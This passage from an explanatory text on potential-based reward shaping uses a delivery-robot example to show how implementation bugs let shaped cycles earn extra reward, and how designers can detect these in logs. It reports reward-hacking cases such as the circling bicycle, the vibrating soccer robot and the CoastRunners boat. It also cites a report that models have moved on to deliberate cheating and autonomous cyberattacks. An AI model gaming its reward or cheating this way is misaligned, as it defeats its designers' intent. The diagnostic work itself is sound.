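| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential helped on the lava task because it led the agent to the gap, which agents without shaping often failed to find. The straight-line potential could lead the agent toward the lava. With this potential and the larger view, 53% of early training episodes ended in the lava, compared with 23% without shaping. On the wall task, agents with the larger view learned well without shaping, so it had little to improve.

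With the smaller view, three of the ten shortest-path runs on the wall task got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that discounting was giving the agent a small reward for every step it spent away from the goal. They shifted the potential to turn this reward into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown. They suggest that the shaped values may be hard for the network to learn because the potential depends on the agent's position on the map, which the agent can't see. The tasks were episodic and the rewards discounted, so the size of these effects may differ in continuing tasks.

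Preserving the best policy can also make a bonus less helpful. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are so rare that agents need a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested several earlier methods, including Behboudian and colleagues', that adjust this bonus so it cannot change the best policy. None of them did better than the unadjusted bonus, but the paper's own method did. It changes the bonus only when the bonus would alter which action looks best.

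## How can a shaped cycle pay after all?

Potential differences sum to zero around every cycle only if the learner receives each one in full. This can fail when a program adds a bonus and never subtracts it, uses the wrong discount factor, cuts off large rewards, ignores a reset, or changes a potential between the robot's arrival and departure. In the delivery example, any of these mistakes can make the printer run look better than the mailroom run.

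The designer can find most of these faults in a log of the robot's steps. For each step, the program should record the states before and after, the task reward, and the reward the learner finally used. The designer cuts the log at every visit to Home and, for each piece, subtracts the total task reward from the total reward the learner used. For an average-reward learner with a fixed potential, the difference should be zero, apart from rounding. A walking robot may never return to exactly the same joint angles, so its designer can instead take any stretch of the log and check that the difference equals the last state's potential minus the first state's.

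### A bonus that the program never takes back

Suppose the designer adds 10 whenever the robot reaches the printer and deducts nothing when it leaves. The printer run then gives rewards of 10 and 4, a mean of 7, compared with 3 for the mailroom run. Any bonus above 2 would put the printer run ahead. In the log, every printer run has a surplus of 10 and every mailroom run has a surplus of 0. The designer can fix this by turning the bonus into a potential of 10 at the printer, which subtracts the 10 on the way Home.

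In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded the bicycle agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it earned reward by riding in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Circles of a certain size are also physically very stable for a bicycle, which made them easy to keep up.

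Suppose a bicycle receives a reward of 1 for each metre it moves towards a distant goal and no penalty for moving away. Riding in a circle with a radius of 20 metres takes it 40 metres closer and then 40 metres further away, so each lap earns 40. If the reward came from a potential based on distance, the bicycle would lose that 40 as it moved away. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping failures to added rewards that did not come from a potential.

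Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recall a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. If the reward had come from a potential for being in contact with the ball, it would have been subtracted each time contact ended.

A cycle that yields extra reward can consist of standing still. Forbes and colleagues also describe agents that earn a bonus for seeing things they can't predict and end up watching a screen of random images. They developed a way to convert such bonuses into potential-based form for episodic tasks. In two small grid environments, this conversion stopped the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy.

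### The wrong discount factor

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the shaping formula must use the same discount factor as the learner's update. Suppose a discounted learner has γ = 0.9 and the printer has a potential of 10. The table compares the discounted values at Home under the correct formula and under the undiscounted one.

| Added reward | On reaching the printer | On returning Home | Printer runs, value at Home | Mailroom runs, value at Home |
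|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 18.95 | 24.03 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 9 | −10 | 18.95 | 24.03 |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 10 | −10 | 24.21 | 24.03 |

With the undiscounted formula, the robot receives 10 and then loses 10 one step later, but the learner weights that loss by 0.9. Each printer run therefore gains 10 − 9 = 1. Over all future runs this adds 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, to the printer's value, which makes it higher than the mailroom's. Any potential above about 9.7 has this effect.

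The error does less harm when γ is closer to 1. With γ = 0.99, the printer's potential would have to exceed about 189 to reverse the choice, because each run gains only 1% of the potential and the mailroom's lead is much larger.

The designer can't detect this mistake from the plain surplus, since 10 and −10 add up to zero. For a discounted learner, the designer should multiply each added reward by γ once for every step since the robot left Home. If Home has a potential of 0, these weighted rewards should sum to zero on every run, but with the undiscounted formula they sum to 1 on the printer run.

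The opposite mistake is to use the discounted formula in an average-reward learner. The added rewards around a cycle then sum to −(1 − γ) times the total potential of the states visited. Suppose the designer gives the printer a potential of −30 to steer the robot away from it, and γ = 0.9. The robot loses 27 on reaching the printer and receives 30 on leaving, so each printer run gains 3. This raises the run's mean reward from 2 to 3.5, which makes the printer the better choice.

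Positive potentials can do harm too. A potential of 20 at each of the four mailroom stops, meant to encourage the mailroom run, subtracts 0.1 × 80 = 8 from the run's total reward. This lowers its mean reward from 3 to 1.4, below the printer's 2.

Here the error shows up in the plain surplus, which is 3 on the printer run in the first case and −8 on the mailroom run in the second. The fix is to remove γ from the formula, as Jiang and colleagues do in their average-reward method. A discounted learner with reward centering still needs γ in its shaping formula, even if the designer plans to compare the resulting policies by gain. The designer should then measure gain from the task rewards alone, because discounted shaping changes the average.

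### Clipping and rescaling

Some programs clip rewards, limiting their size to keep learning stable. With a potential of 10 at the printer, the shaped rewards on the printer run are 10 and −6. If the program replaces negative rewards with zero, they become 10 and 0, with a mean of 5. The robot keeps the whole bonus and loses only the 4 it would have earned for the delivery, so the surplus is 6 per run. This is visible in the log only if the program records rewards after clipping.

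Equal limits on positive and negative rewards can also fail. Suppose the mailroom stops have potentials of 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the program limits each added reward to between −5 and 5. The four rises of 3 stay the same, but the fall of 12 on the way Home becomes a fall of 5, so every mailroom run gains 7. Here the better run benefits, but the same pattern of small rises and one large fall on a worse route would favour that route.

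The simplest fix is to choose potentials small enough that no reward reaches the limit. If every potential lies between 0 and some number B, no added reward can exceed B in size. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, keep a learned potential between 0 and 0.9 so that reaching the goal, which earns a reward of 1, still gives a positive reward after shaping.

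If all the rewards are too large, the designer can divide them by a fixed number. Dividing by 10 changes the original means from 2 and 3 to 0.2 and 0.3 and keeps their order. Clipping only the task reward, before adding the potential differences, would avoid a surplus from shaping but could change the task. With an upper limit of 1, each delivery would give a reward of 1, so the printer run would average 0.5 and the mailroom run 0.2.

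A divisor that changes during training causes a different problem. Suppose the program divides rewards by 4 when the robot reaches the printer and by 5 when it leaves, so the potential adds 2.5 but subtracts only 2. These errors fade if the divisor stops changing, but can continue if it keeps changing with the robot's behaviour. Bahrpeyma lists such reward normalisation among the features of modern learning systems that need their own conditions for the guarantee to hold.

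### Resets left out of the sum

When a simulator resets a robot, the potential changes as well, but a program may calculate shaping rewards only for the robot's own actions.

Suppose the printer room has a button that calls a technician, who carries the robot Home in one step for no reward. If the printer has a potential of 10 and the program applies no shaping to the technician's move, the robot can collect 10 every two steps, a mean of 5 per step, without delivering anything. Subtracting the 10 when the robot arrives Home brings the mean down to 0.

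The same thing can happen when someone moves an object. Suppose the potential is 10 while the robot carries a parcel and 0 otherwise. The robot picks up a parcel at the printer and brings it Home, where a clerk takes it away before the next step. If the program treats the empty robot as a fresh start, it never subtracts the 10, and the printer run again has a mean of 7.

A reset can also leave out a rise in potential. If a walking robot's potential increases with its height, a fall subtracts reward, and lifting the robot back onto its feet should restore that reward. A program that resets the robot without counting the lift leaves a net penalty for every fall.

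For an average-reward learner, the designer can fix all these cases by having the program store the potential it last added and subtract that number the next time it calculates a shaping reward, whatever happened in between. To find missing resets in a log, the designer can check that each step begins in the state where the previous one ended. Wherever the two states differ, the program left out a move. In the technician example, the surplus between visits to Home is 10.

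Episodic tasks need a different rule because the agent's score stops accumulating when the episode ends. If the episode ends after N steps, the final state's potential adds γᴺΦ(s_N) to the score. Forbes and colleagues explain that this term may change which policy is best, because the agent can influence its final state s_N. Grześ solved this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the final step.

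This rule can cause a new error in a continuing task. Suppose Home has a potential of −5, every other state has a potential of 0, and the program treats each return Home as the end of an episode. The robot gains 5 on leaving Home but loses nothing on returning, because the program sets the final potential to zero. The printer run now earns 9 in two steps, a mean of 4.5, and the mailroom run earns 20 in five steps, a mean of 4. The extra 5 per run favours the shorter run. The program should instead use Home's actual potential at both ends of the run.

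### Potentials that change during training

Some programs update the potential while the agent is learning. The potentials still cancel if the program subtracts, when the agent leaves a state, the same value that it added on arrival. Devlin and Kudenko write this as

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time the agent arrived in s and t′ is the time it arrived in s′.

Suppose an average-reward learner uses a potential that measures how unfamiliar a place is. The printer's potential is 10 when the robot arrives, falls to 4 because of the visit, and rises back to 10 by the next one. A program that always looks up the latest potential adds 10 on arrival and subtracts 4 on departure, so each printer run gains an extra 6 and its mean reward rises from 2 to 5. If the program instead stores the 10 from arrival and subtracts that on departure, the mean is 2 again.

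The surplus from this mistake equals the amount by which a state's potential falls during the agent's visit. If the potential eventually stops changing, later runs have no surplus. A potential based on recent experience may never stop changing, so the agent can collect the surplus indefinitely.

With the correct formula, the agent can learn even if the potential never converges. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a maze whose best route took 41 steps. In one version, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another, the random potential could be as high as the state's distance to the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, Q-learning learned the 41-step route with either potential, though more slowly than without shaping. Earlier work had assumed that an agent could not converge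 before its potential did.

A changing potential is no longer equivalent to a choice of initial values, because the initial values can't include later changes. Two agents that start with equivalent values may therefore explore differently, even though both can still learn the best policy.

When a learner stores past steps and reuses them, mixing shaping rewards from different versions of the potential can cause a surplus. For example, if the stored step to the printer still adds the old potential of 10, while the step back subtracts a new potential of 4, the shaping rewards add up to a gain of 6 on the printer run. In Müller and Kudenko's method, a vision-language model compares pairs of images to judge which is closer to the goal, and a neural network learns a potential from its answers. After each update to this network, the program recalculates the shaping rewards of all the stored steps,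 so they all use the same version of the potential.

The log test also changes slightly. For an average-reward learner, the surplus between two visits to Home should equal Home's potential at the second visit minus its potential at the first. If the program recalculates stored rewards, the designer should instead check every stored step against the latest version of the potential.

### When the task reward pays for the wrong cycle

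Correct shaping does not fix mistakes in the task reward. Suppose the delivery robot's owner accidentally sets the printer reward to 8 instead of 4. The printer run now has a mean reward of 4 and is the best policy under the task reward. No potential can change this, because the surplus is zero on every cycle. A well-chosen potential may help the robot learn the wrong run sooner.

The boat-racing agent in CoastRunners had the same kind of problem. OpenAI had assumed that the game's score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. But the game gave points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, so the agent scored well by circling in a lagoon, even though the boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

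A potential that increased with progress around the course would not have reduced the boat's reward for circling, because the targets would have given as much reward as before. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites the boat as an early, simple example of a model exploiting its score, and reports that models have since progressed to deliberate cheating and coordinated autonomous cyberattacks.

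The fix in such cases is to change the task reward. In the delivery example, any printer reward below 6 makes the mailroom run the better choice again. For tasks where the right reward is harder to specify, OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations or from people's ratings of the agent's behaviour. It also suggested training on many similar games, so that an agent could learn that racing games are usually about finishing the race. But an agent trained this way on games with small penalties for leaving the road might also leave it where the consequences are serious.

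To look for such mistakes in a log, the designer can rank the cycles by task reward per step and watch recordings of the highest-scoring ones. Someone who knows the purpose of the task has to judge whether a high-scoring cycle is the intended work, because this can't be determined from the rewards alone.
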